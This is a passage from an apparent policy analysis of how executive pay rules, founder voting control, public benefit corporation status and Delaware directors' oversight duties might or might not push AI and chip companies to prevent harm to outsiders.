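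The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) argues that the current rules are so complex that they often fail to give investors a clear picture. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that many investors find it difficult to follow a share award from grant to payout. A new table would show the status of each award, which could make it easier to study vesting for the two remaining executives. Edmans and colleagues' research relied on details that the SEC first required in 2006.

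Companies could still choose to report other executives' pay, but would have to complete all three new tables for each person. If the SEC adopts the rule in 2027, companies whose financial year ends in December could start using it in their 2028 proxy statements and would have to use it from 2029.

### Founders with extra votes

Alphabet has shares with no vote, one vote and ten votes, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the ten-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. If a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and other people own the rest in one-vote shares, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or about 53% of the total. No outsider can take over the company or replace its board without the founder's consent, which removes one of the main reasons Stein gives for short-termism.

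Hoffman (2026), in *AI executives are thinking in centuries*, argues that technology leaders who control their companies care less about the short-term share price. Alphabet was selling a 100-year bond, and in one quarter it had spent only 16% of its profit on share buybacks, the lowest proportion in eight years. Hoffman also warned that investors' patience with such long-term bets was fading.

Founders who are patient about profit are not necessarily cautious about harm. Alphabet and Meta have similar voting structures that give their founders extra votes, but Google DeepMind scored well above Meta in the AI Safety Index, and Google was hastier with Bard than with Gemini 4 Argon. Two companies are too few to settle the matter, but the evidence so far fits the view that extra votes free founders to pursue their own aims, whether or not those aims are cautious.

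Studies of other industries also give little reason to expect caution. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found in 2003 that after US states made hostile takeovers harder, managers paid workers more and opened and closed fewer plants, and productivity fell. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that chief executives earned more, and companies more often made acquisitions that hurt shareholders, where insiders' voting power exceeded their ownership by a wider margin.

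A 2020 study of US greenhouse gas emissions by Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster came closer to measuring harm to outsiders. Independent private firms polluted less than comparable listed firms, but those backed by private equity or venture capital did not. This fits the idea that demanding investors make pollution worse. But listed firms emitted less when mutual funds owned more of their shares, so some outside investors may restrain a company.

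Founder control reduces those investors' influence. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) supports a proposal asking Microsoft to assess whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025 and returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026. One of the proposal's backers says 56% of investors other than insiders supported a human-rights assessment at the software company Palantir. If insiders held half the votes at a company and opposed such a proposal, 56% support among everyone else would amount to 28% overall.

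Some companies give extra votes to any investor who holds shares long enough. A 2014 French law doubles the votes of registered shares after two years unless shareholders opt out. An investor with 10% of the shares would have about 18% of the votes if nobody else qualified. The rule is meant to reward patience, but it also strengthens large owners who never planned to sell. In 2015 the French state temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault to stop other shareholders from opting out, and secured double votes.

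### Public benefit corporations

A company can also change its legal purpose. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI reorganised its business as one in 2025. The largest hyperscalers are ordinary corporations.

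Delaware's public benefit corporation law gives directors more freedom to spend money on safety than ordinary corporate law does, but does little to make them spend it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with other interests, so the victim of a fraud run on rented servers has no claim under this law. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an outside audit. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company into an ordinary corporation. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had given up that status by 2024.

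Anthropic and OpenAI, both public benefit corporations, had the highest scores in the AI Safety Index, but founders who already care about safety may be more likely to choose this legal form. Both companies have weakened their promises to pause. Anthropic also created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect some of its directors. Such a trust could protect safety better than a broad legal purpose, because directors have more reason to listen to people who can replace them.

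### Directors' duty of oversight

Delaware law governs the boards of Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon. Under a standard from the 1996 Caremark case, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. Carelessness is not enough. The judge in that case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for someone suing directors to win on.

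In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit accusing the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, of failing to monitor food safety. Three people had died in 2015 after eating the company's contaminated products. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no procedure for managers to report problems to directors. The court considered food safety "mission critical" because the company made only ice cream, and found that following the regulator's rules did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Blue Bell was not listed on a stock exchange, so the duty to monitor safety also covers companies that face no quarterly forecasts.

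In 2021 a Delaware court let a similar claim go ahead against Boeing's directors over two crashes of its 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and management's reports to the board focused on production and business matters. The case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, because shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. The victims' families had to bring their own claims. Both rulings decided only that a case could go ahead, not that the directors were liable.

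Export compliance may well count as mission critical for a chip company. Export rules determine where Nvidia can sell its main products, and a company could lose its export privileges over a serious violation. The committee that Nvidia announced in November 2026 provides the kind of board oversight that Blue Bell lacked. It also makes warnings about customers such as Megaspeed more likely to reach directors, who would risk liability if they knowingly ignored them. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that senior managers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings in their own area.

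A claim over AI misuse would be harder to win. In 2022 a Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds, but dismissed the claim against its directors because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company broke a law on cybersecurity. A cloud company whose customers commit fraud could use the same defence if no law required it to vet them. The argument that vetting customers is mission critical would be stronger against an AI cloud that only rents out chips than against Microsoft, which has many other businesses and is incorporated in Washington state.

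Directors can satisfy the standard without making the company much safer. A committee that meets every quarter and keeps careful minutes is good evidence of effort, even if it accepts weak vetting. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a board more reason to ask for information than to spend money acting on it.

### Which lever reaches harm to outsiders

In the earlier example, a $10 million security measure would prevent a $30 million fraud against strangers. Longer vesting would not lead a self-interested manager to approve the measure, because the company would never bear the loss. Founder control would help only if the founder cared about the victims. A public benefit corporation could buy the measure with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but could also decide against it.

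Executive pay could change the decision if the board counted harm to outsiders when setting bonuses. At Microsoft, saving $10 million would have added about $1,600 to Nadella's 2025 bonus. A penalty of 1% of the harm would cost him $300,000, so he would expect to earn more by approving the security measure even if the chance of detecting the fraud were only one in 100. Shareholders would be hard to persuade to accept such a penalty, since they would pay for the measure and outsiders would benefit. The company would also need an outside auditor to measure the harm.

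Oversight duties look more dependable where a law already protects outsiders, because directors cannot treat breaking the law as an ordinary business choice. A legal duty to vet customers would also give boards a reason to check that managers were vetting them. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips already creates such a duty for large customers linked to China and certain other countries, but not for domestic ones.
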